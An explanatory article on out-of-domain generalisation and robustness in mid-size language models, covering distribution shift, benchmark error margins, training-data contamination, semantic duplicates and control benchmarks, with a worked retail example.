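# Out-of-domain generalisation and robustness of mid-size language models

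## Models, domains and kinds of shift

Out-of-domain generalisation is a language model's ability to do a task on material unlike what its developers trained it on or its users tested it on. Robustness is how well the model's performance holds when its inputs, or the conditions under which it runs, change. Both matter most to organisations that download a model and run it on their own documents, because they can usually look up its scores on public tests but can rarely find out which texts went into its training.

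A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-size model has roughly 10 to 100 billion parameters in total. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

### How developers make and score a model

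Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it further to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that pass a check more likely. Alibaba's reward system for Qwen3.8-Max ran the model's code, judged its text and rendered images against rubrics, and used AI agents to inspect the results. Models that go through RL often write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought.

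Anyone who downloads the model can train it further with SFT or RL on their own data, and many do. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual result is an accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The score depends on both the model and the test settings. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says on the Qwen3.8-27B model card that it corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and reran the rival models on the corrected version. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, however, it used the officially reported score. The 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B and the 53.4 for Opus 4.6 therefore come from different test conditions, although they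 appear in the same row of the table.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model uses practically all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest.

Such a model has two sizes. Total parameters determine how much memory it needs, because the next token may go to any expert and so all of them must be loaded. Active parameters, the ones that process a given token, determine most of the arithmetic and so most of the running cost. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B gives both sizes, about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active per token. At two bytes per parameter, it fills 60 gigabytes, like any other 30-billion-parameter model, but it does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic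 per token. The definition of mid-size uses total parameters because memory limits who can run the model.

Neither total nor active parameter count measures a model's ability. Alibaba Cloud reports that the dense Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, on all the major coding benchmarks. The two models belong to different generations, so newer training probably explains more of this than density does, but the result is still a reason not to rank models by parameter count. The active count can also understate how much computation a model does. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 26.4 billion parameters and activates 3.4 billion, but it sends each token through its middle layers three times. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the figure at 5.4 billion per token when the repeats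 are counted.

### What is on offer, and why organisations choose it

Mid-size models with downloadable weights are replaced by newer ones within months. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that also accepts images and video, came out in August 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, the same month, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Both models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Inkling 2 Mini followed in November. HeadTopics' Japanese report on that release, *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される*, includes Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B A4B among the peers of Inkling 2 Mini. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters.

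Mid-size models account for a minority of downloads. theCUBE Research finds that, among repositories that declare a size, models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1%, which leaves about 16% for those in between. But Qwen3.8-27B drew more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site, according to 凤凰网.

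Privacy is one reason to want such a model. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes a bank's choice as either sending customer data to a cloud vendor or keeping it in the building. The hardware can be modest. Inkling 2 Mini's weights take up about 20 gigabytes, and Thinking Machines asks for a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* names lower cost and a desire for control among the forces behind open models generally. An organisation with its own copy controls when the version changes, so its test results still apply until then.

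The savings are harder to estimate. Hugging Face's report puts the cost of leading open models at about a tenth of closed ones in some uses, but that compares list prices for hosted models, and an organisation with its own machines pays for hardware and staff instead. In the developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common challenge was infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27% of 1,411 respondents, while 18% named difficulty evaluating or comparing models.

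### Covariate, label and concept shift

A domain is a body of tasks and texts that share subject, style, format or source. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a mid-size model to mark customer emails as urgent or routine, and it works well enough that the legal department asks for the same service for the letters it receives. Moving from the emails to the letters is a change of domain. If x is a message and y its correct label, the joint distribution p(x, y) describes how frequently each pair occurs. This distribution differs between the emails and the letters, and statisticians distinguish the ways in which it can differ.

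Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. The letters are longer and more formal than the emails, and they quote statutes. If the retailer would treat each letter exactly as it would an email with the same content, the shift is purely covariate. The model may still fail, because its fine-tuning data included few messages like these.

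Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of messages under each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model catches 90% of urgent emails and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones. In an ordinary week, 50 in 1,000 emails are urgent, so the model raises 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones, and roughly half of its flags are correct. If a product recall makes 400 in 1,000 emails urgent, the same model raises 360 correct flags and 30 false ones, and 92% of its flags are correct. A team that tested the model only during the recall would overestimate the share of its flags that are correct in an ordinary week.

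In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes. For example, "Please reply within 14 days" is a common courtesy in a customer's email but may start a legal deadline in a solicitor's letter, so the same words need different labels.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Comparing unlabelled letters with unlabelled emails will show that the inputs have changed. For label shift, it may be enough to re-estimate how common urgent messages are and adjust the threshold for flagging them. Detecting concept shift requires a sample labelled by someone who knows what the letters mean. Language models allow an easy remedy that older classifiers did not, which is to state the new rule in the prompt, but whether the model follows it has to be tested. The retailer's move from emails to letters will almost certainly involve all three shifts at once. When a model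 writes free text instead of picking a label, the same idea applies, with y as the set of acceptable answers, but it is much harder to measure.

### Out of which domain?

Each of these definitions compares two distributions, so each needs a reference distribution. The retailer can use its emails, but someone who downloads Qwen3.8-27B and uses it unchanged has no obvious equivalent. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that pretraining already covers a vast range of situations and warns that general robustness tests therefore have a problem with leaked test data. Web-scale pretraining data surely includes legal letters, so the letters are out-of-domain relative to the retailer's fine-tuning set but in-domain relative to pretraining.

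Usually nobody outside the developer can check the statement about pretraining. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Qwen's card for Qwen3.8-27B gives the number of layers and attention heads but does not describe the training data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* counts the 27-billion-parameter model among the larger model's "distilled descendants", meaning that it learned partly from the larger model's outputs, so the larger model's training data may also be relevant. Alibaba has not disclosed that data either. One exception is a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla's technology chief, released its model's weights, data and training code together.

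Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, faced the same difficulty and avoided it by training a small model of 25 million parameters from scratch on data they knew completely. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories should contain essentially no typing errors, so typos are new to that model. The researchers then added typos to the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model a little below mid-size. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

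Suresh and colleagues describe the typos as out-of-distribution in both experiments. That is doubtful for Llama, since the web is full of typos and its pretraining data must have included a great many. The drop is still real, and if anything the result is more useful, because it suggests that a model can fail to cope with something even when it was in the pretraining data.

The description "out-of-domain" is incomplete without a named reference set. The sensible choice is a set the evaluator can read, either the fine-tuning data or the benchmark used to choose the model. It also helps to state whether the new material differs in subject, style, format or source. Contamination, the presence of test items or their equivalents in the training data, needs a separate check whatever the reference set.

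### Three separate questions

To find out whether the model works in the new domain, the retailer needs to test it on legal letters with trustworthy labels and compare the results with those for email. A lower score may only mean that letters are harder for every model. One way to allow for this is to measure effective robustness, which is the out-of-domain score minus the score predicted from in-domain performance.

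To test whether the model gives the same answers after changes that should make no difference, the retailer needs several versions of the same letters, for example with a typo or with the instructions reworded. It should also test the model as it will actually run, perhaps after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. New letters are unsuitable for these comparisons because a different letter may call for a different answer.

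A model may sort letters well and summarise contracts badly, so a score on a narrow test may not predict wider performance. Measuring how closely the two are related requires scores for many models, or for one model on many tasks.

Published work often merges these questions. Zhang and colleagues separate altered prompts from use outside the training distribution, but they put hallucination and efficient fine-tuning methods in the second category. Suresh and colleagues count typos, jailbreak prompts and changes in language style as out-of-distribution inputs. A claim that a model has "good OOD robustness" could be based on any of these, so it is worth checking which test was used.

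### How uncertain a score is

An accuracy from a finite test is an estimate. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either way. Take a model that scores 85% on 130 items. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/130), or 3.1 percentage points, so the score is uncertain by about 6 points either way and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 91%. Precision is expensive, because half the interval takes four times the items. To get within 2 points at this level of accuracy, the tester needs about 1,225.

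Developers often publish scores without margins of error. Qwen reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8-27B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and 87.8% for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. Each score is uncertain by more than 4 points either way, so the 1.4-point gain could easily be luck. On DeepSWE 1.1, a coding test, Qwen3.6-27B scored 13.3% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance even if the test had only 50 tasks.

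When two models take the same test, a paired comparison is tighter. Suppose model A gets 111 of 130 items right and model B gets 102, a gap of 6.9 points. If the tester treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 4.8 points and the interval runs from about −2 to 16, which includes no difference at all. But the models agree on most items, since an easy letter is easy for both, and those items carry no information about which is better. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. With d = (b − c)/n for the gap, its standard error is

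√(((b + c)/n − d²)/n)

With b = 10 and c = 1, that comes to 2.5 points, and the interval runs from about 2 to 12. The test and the totals are the same, but now there is decent evidence that A is better. The calculation requires per-item results, which is a good reason to save them.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. If the 130 questions cover 13 contracts, with ten questions on each, a model that misreads one contract will tend to miss several questions together. A correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same contract widens the margin of error from 6 points either way to nearly 12. The first formula also breaks down when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 130 items right. The rule of three is a better guide in that case, and puts the upper limit for the true error rate at about 3/n, or 2.3%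 here.

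## Checking that a test domain is new to the model

A model may score highly on a set of legal letters because it handles legal letters well, or because its training data contained those letters or very similar ones. The evaluator can't tell which from the score alone, so they need some evidence that a domain is new to the model before measuring how the model does in it.

Searching the training data gives the only direct evidence of whether a test domain is new to the model. If the developer doesn't release that data, the evaluator can write private test items, use material published after the model's release, or build an artificial domain that the training data is unlikely to cover. Measuring how well the model predicts the text is the easiest check, but it gives the weakest evidence. None of these methods can rule out that the training data contained something equivalent to a test item,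 though a search can prove that it contained the item itself.

### Semantic duplicates

The simplest form of contamination is a test question copied word for word into the training data, and a text search will find it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, also searched for semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. For example, one test task asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data contained a function that does this in another programming language.

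The definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the problem statements differed and only the underlying algorithm was the same. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15%. One could fairly object that a student who recognises a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar story has learned something, which is the point of training. Counting duplicates cannot settle this objection, which depends on whether training on them improves the wider skill or only the score on one benchmark. The researchers tested that separately.

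### Searching the training data

A search needs a model with published training data. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, from AllenAI, and searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model first turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar content point in similar directions. For a test item with vector a and a passage with vector b, the cosine similarity is

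a·b / (|a| |b|)

and it is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The researchers took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages. For MBPP, a test of entry-level Python programming, and for CodeForces, they asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge 100 candidates per test item from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted. The judging matters because similarity is only a rough guide: practically no pairs below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 the share was only 60–85%.

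Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of CodeForces items. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, was in the RL data word for word. The Olmo team had reported a rise in ZebraLogic score from 28.4% before the RL stage to 32.9% after it, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies likely caused it. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

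These figures are probably too low. The search covered little of the pretraining data. When the researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. However, the judge wrongly labelled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates, and with hundreds of candidates per test item, one such error is enough to make a clean item look duplicated. These errors cannot explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates. On CodeForces, the judge labelled none of the unrelated pairs as duplicates.

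The embedding step took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, embedding the whole pretraining corpus on the same GPUs would take about 200 days. Judging can take less compute with a fine-tuned model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned to recognise MBPP duplicates, found 89% of those in a held-out set and rarely flagged a non-duplicate.

Most mid-size models have no published pretraining corpus to search. The evaluator can still search the fine-tuning data, which is usually small. An open web corpus is also worth searching as a stand-in. A match there suggests that other developers, who draw on the same web, have the item in their training data too, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the item is new to the model.

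### What standard filters leave behind

Developers remove test items from their training data, a step called decontamination, and sometimes cite it in model reports as reassurance. Nearly all the methods they disclose look for strings of text that appear in both a test item and a training item, such as a run of 13 words. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter but does not describe it. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than about 6.5% of them.

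| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison slightly understates how well string-matching filters work, because the Olmo team had already run one on this data and presumably removed some of the duplicates such filters can catch. But an evaluator downloads a model whose developer has already filtered the data, so the duplicates that remain are the ones that matter. A developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its data is evidence against verbatim copies but almost no evidence against semantic duplicates.

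### What duplicates do to a score

To find out whether duplicates affect accuracy, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves, and on a control benchmark for a related ability to see whether any gain extended beyond the original benchmark. The controls were True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

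| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
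| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points on mysteries whose duplicates the model had never seen, while the control hardly changed. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Similarity of topic alone did not produce the gain. When they fine-tuned on the non-duplicate passages closest to MuSR items, accuracy stayed within 3 points of where it began. Shallow generalisation is a problem for evaluators, who often hold back part of a test set and treat success on that part as proof of a general skill.

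The results were different on the other two benchmarks. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles made almost no difference to accuracy, but puzzles that the researchers had shuffled, moved to new categories and paraphrased lowered it by more than 8 points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control's score by nearly 12 points, so that gain was not shallow. The 7-point gain on unseen MBPP items is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of 3.4 points and the interval for the gain includes zero if the two scores are treated as independent.

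The controls are the weakest part of the experiment. Olmo 3 scores 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that a model can barely do is poorly suited to detecting improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Flat scores on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that the gains were narrow.

A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates from the top 0.1% were duplicates, which suggests that roughly 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To apply that rate to MuSR, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, three base models scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained on clean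 data.

| Base model | Clean data | With duplicates | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

Spiesberger and colleagues describe this as the natural rate, but it is high for MuSR. The rate comes from MBPP, a benchmark full of common tasks, whereas the search found no MuSR duplicates. Because all 125 mysteries were duplicated at once, the duplicates also made up 5% of the training data. For Olmo, there was no gap on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Still, the effect appeared in three models from two developers and was statistically significant in all three.

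All of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the first experiment used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. These results don't show whether a 30- or 70-billion-parameter model would turn the same duplicates into a broader skill or just absorb them faster.

### Writing private items

Test items that have never been online cannot be in a web corpus. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites the finding that some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8k, a public test of school mathematics, than on GSM1k, an uncontaminated version. This gap is hard to explain unless something about the public test had leaked into training.

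Writing new questions takes expert time. If a lawyer needs half an hour to write a question, answer it and have a colleague check the answer, 130 questions take 65 hours. At 85% accuracy, that many questions still leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, as calculated earlier. The questions also lose their value once they leak, so the evaluator should run them on its own machines, which a downloaded model allows, and keep them out of hosted services that may store prompts.

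Private items can still have semantic duplicates. If a programmer writes fifty simple Python exercises, most will be tasks like summing a nested list or finding the common elements of two lists, and the MBPP search suggests that the training data already contains every one. The best protection is to start from material specific to the organisation. A question about how one retailer's returns policy applies to a particular letter is less likely to have an equivalent on the web than a general question about contract law.

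### Using material newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on an article that appeared after its release. Testing on such articles is much cheaper than commissioning new questions, because the material already exists, and it works for closed models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in materials science and genomics, with test sets that postdate its models' knowledge cutoffs.

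Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) applied it to epidemiology in *EpiQAL*, a set of multiple-choice questions about research articles on neglected tropical diseases. Part A covers facts stated in the article, and part B covers conclusions that require several steps. In part C, the model must work out the article's conclusions without seeing its discussion section. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the questions, three other models voted on every answer option, and a person decided the borderline cases. An answer counts as correct only if the model selects all the right options and no others.

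The main set draws on 500 articles from a journal founded in 2007, so many of them may be in the models' training data. To check whether that mattered, Wei and colleagues built a second set in the same way from 96 articles published in March 2026, after the release of all but one of the 14 models they compared. The table gives the accuracy of the three mid-size models on the main set and on the second set.

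| Model | A: facts | B: inference | C: conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 → 85.2 | 74.3 → 72.4 | 54.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.2 → 87.5 | 57.3 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9 → 70.5 | 65.1 → 63.2 | 58.0 → 59.1 |

With fewer than 100 new questions in each part, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so most of these changes could be chance. The average across all 14 models moved by less than 2 points on each part, so memorised articles were probably not inflating the original scores by much. This is more convincing evidence than the rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 that Wei and colleagues stress, because the models would also have kept almost the same order if they had all memorised the old articles equally well.

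This is probably because the model is given the article. Without it, Qwen3-32B fell from 87% to zero on part A. On part B it still scored 48%, far above the 21% expected from guessing at random, so many of those questions can be answered from general knowledge or from clues in the options. Evaluators who test a model on new documents should also run the questions without them, because a question the model can answer without the document doesn't test whether it can read a new one.

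A recent publication date is limited evidence that a test domain is new to the model. An article from March may have been online as a preprint for months before that. More importantly, a new paper about dengue resembles hundreds of old ones in vocabulary, methods and layout. The March articles were new documents in a familiar domain, so the stable scores don't show how the model would perform in an unfamiliar one. The evidence also doesn't carry over to the next version of the model, which may have trained on the same articles.

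### Building an artificial domain

One way to find a test domain that is new to a model is to choose one the web barely covers. EsoLang-Bench sets 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately strange. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning. A program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. Nobody releases products written in these languages, so model developers have little reason to train for them.

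A program must pass all six of a problem's test cases to count as a solution. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the full documentation of each language and tried five ways of prompting them. They also ran the same problems in Python and JavaScript, where the top models solved all of them. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any esoteric language, solving 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98 when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, and none solved anything in Whitespace. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average. The benchmark has no results for mid-size models. The closest in size is Qwen3-235B, which never scored above 3.8%. All these models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

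The Python version is a well-chosen control because it rules out the explanation that the problems themselves are too hard, but the languages could still be too hard. Brainfuck has eight commands and a strip of memory cells, and a person who knew it well would still need far longer to write a sorting program in it than in Python. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the syntax is exotic by design. Their breakdown of GPT-5.4's errors partly helps to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. In the three rarest languages, 70–100% of the model's attempts failed before the program could start, which suggests that it had not learned the grammar. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing.

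The distance between the artificial domain and a known one makes a large difference. In earlier work that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. An evaluator who builds such a test has to decide how unfamiliar to make it. For the retailer, a sensible version might apply invented urgency rules with made-up category names to ordinary letters. This takes a few days of work, and a program can mark the answers. It tests whether the model can follow unfamiliar rules, but it does not replace a test on the retailer's real rules.

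### Measuring surprisal

Anyone who runs a model can read off the probability it gives to each token. The surprisal of a token is

−ln p(token | the tokens before it)

and the average over a text is the model's loss on it. A loss of 3.6 means that the typical token received a probability of about 1 in 36, while at 0.035 the figure is about 97%. The calculation needs only one pass through the text and no labels, so it costs almost nothing.

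A high average surprisal suggests that the text is unlike the training data. But a list of serial numbers has high surprisal in any domain, and legal boilerplate has low surprisal even in a contract about something new. Surprisal also depends on wording, so it can miss semantic duplicates, which repeat training content in different words. The measure is best for comparisons, such as letters against emails of the same length, or a public test against newly written questions of the same kind. If the public questions have much lower surprisal, the model may have been trained on them.

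In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 verbatim copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They estimated that a model trained on clean data would never get below a loss of 3.59 on the test, however much computation it used. Almost all the models got below that with a single copy in the data. Accuracy stayed near its starting level up to about ten copies and jumped at around a hundred, so the leak was detectable from the loss at far fewer copies than from accuracy. The gain came entirely from memorisation, since it disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models are about a hundredth the size of a mid-size model and were trained on far less text. The researchers also found that further training on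 fresh data weakens the effect, so one copy among trillions of tokens would probably be much harder to detect.

### Why contamination detectors fail on reasoning models

Many contamination detectors refine this comparison. They rely on a model giving higher probability to items it trained on than to similar items it did not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models that write out a chain of thought (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*). They took models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that were already trained to reason and fine-tuned them on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked reasoning. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.8% to 69.2%. Most detectors did little better than guessing which questions the model had seen.

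Training had raised the probabilities of seen and unseen questions by about the same amount. The model seems to have learned a way of reasoning that suits the whole benchmark instead of memorising particular answers, so there was no gap to detect. This fits the MuSR result, in which performance on seen and unseen mysteries improved equally. Detection is also harder because the detectors must score the model's own answers without the reasoning texts used in training.

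RL can hide contamination that was detectable earlier. Wang and colleagues first contaminated an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model through SFT. Given one seen and one unseen question, a loss-based detector could then identify the seen one about 75% of the time. After RL on clean questions, that fell to about 61%, although much of the inflated test score remained. They traced the drop to clipping, which is commonly used to limit how much any one answer can change the model in an update. Without clipping, detection accuracy hardly fell. Most current mid-size models have been through some kind of SFT and RL, so a clean result from a detector should be treated as very weak evidence that the test questions are new to the model.

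### Pairing every test with a control

Since no check can prove that a domain is new, the evaluator should plan for undetected duplicates. A control benchmark helps here, because a gain that comes from duplicates of one test will often fail to appear on another test of the same ability. If T is accuracy on the target test, C is accuracy on the control, and the subscripts stand for two models or for one model before and after fine-tuning, the quantity of interest is

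(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

and, because the two tests contain different items, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two gains. For the most altered MuSR duplicates, the gain was 21.9 points on unseen items and 1.5 on the control. The difference is 20.4 points, with an interval from about 9 to 32. Most of that uncertainty comes from the control, so a small control set is a false economy.

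For the retailer that wants to move its model from emails to legal letters, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Search the fine-tuning emails for each test letter, first for shared strings and then by embedding, and read the closest matches. Remove any test letter with a duplicate.
2. Build the target test from private letters, preferably ones written after the model's release, and keep them on the company's own machines.
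3. Choose a control that needs the same judgement on material from elsewhere, such as letters to a different business with the urgent ones marked. The model should score well above chance on it and well below 100%, and it should have about as many items as the target.
4. Rewrite some of the target letters as plain emails with the same content. If the model fails on both versions, the cases are hard. If it fails only on the letters, the form of the letters is the problem.
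5. Run the current model and every candidate on all three sets, with the same prompt and settings, and save the result for each item.
6. Treat a gain on the target as general only if the control also improves. If the control stays flat, write new target items from a different source and test again before relying on the gain.
7. Record what the checks covered, for example "no duplicates among the 100 closest passages in the fine-tuning data; pretraining data not available", and avoid calling the domain simply "unseen".

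## Measuring how far performance falls in a new domain

Suppose the retailer tests its model on equal numbers of urgent and routine messages, and the model gets 92% of the emails right but only 84% of the legal letters. Some of that 8-point drop may only reflect that letters are harder to sort, and no standard measure shows how much. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) describe robustness evaluation as fragmented and without unified metrics, so a published "drop" could be any of several quantities.

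To choose a model, the retailer should look mainly at the raw score on letters and the worst score across several kinds of letter. The gap between emails and letters shows how much the email score overstates performance on letters. Effective robustness, which adjusts for in-domain performance, is mostly a research tool. It requires many comparable models and can produce opposite results when the models have different training data.

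### Raw scores and gaps

If aᵢₙ is accuracy in-domain and aₒᵤₜ is accuracy out-of-domain, the absolute gap is

aᵢₙ − aₒᵤₜ

and the relative gap is

(aᵢₙ − aₒᵤₜ) / aᵢₙ

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The absolute gaps are 5 and 14 points, and the relative gaps are 6% and 16%. Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model. B is still the better choice for someone who has to process the shifted material, because it is more accurate on that material.

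Gaps can also be small for bad reasons. A model that guesses on both tests has no gap at all. If guessing gives an accuracy of c, a fairer relative gap counts only the points above chance:

(aᵢₙ − aₒᵤₜ) / (aᵢₙ − c)

Suppose a test has two equally likely answers, so that guessing scores 50%. If model A falls from 80% to 75% in the new domain, it loses 5 of its 30 points above chance, or 17%. If model B falls from 90% to 76%, it loses 14 of its 40 points above chance, or 35%.

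None of these formulas allows for the difficulty of the new material. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, calls measuring the drop a "crucial but subtle question" and chooses the in-domain comparison case by case. It also leaves out datasets on which standard models showed no large drop, so its results don't show how large drops usually are. One way to check difficulty is to test people on the same material. According to Taori and colleagues, people label the standard ImageNet photographs and a newer replication of them about equally well, so the models' lower scores on the replication aren't simply due to harder pictures. The retailer could ask two people to sort the same emails and letters independently. If they disagree more often about the letters, some of the 8 points is probably due to the letters being harder to sort.

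Another approach keeps the test material fixed and changes the training data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, divided by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on prompts and responses from one group. They fine-tuned a second copy, the oracle, on data from the group used for testing. GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the same 100 prompts. Across 192 pairings, with base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the first copy lost to the oracle in 73% of comparisons on average. When the groups were different types of user, it lost 88%.

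Seegmiller and Preum describe these results as large performance drops, but a loss rate only measures how often the judge preferred the oracle, not how strongly. In the comparisons over time, the oracle had also been trained on more recent responses, possibly from better OpenAI models, which may account for some of its advantage. The retailer could still use this design by fine-tuning a second copy of its model on legal letters, excluding the test letters, and running both copies on the test. If the second copy also scores about 84%, that amount of training on letters doesn't help, and the letters are probably just harder.

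### Worst-domain score

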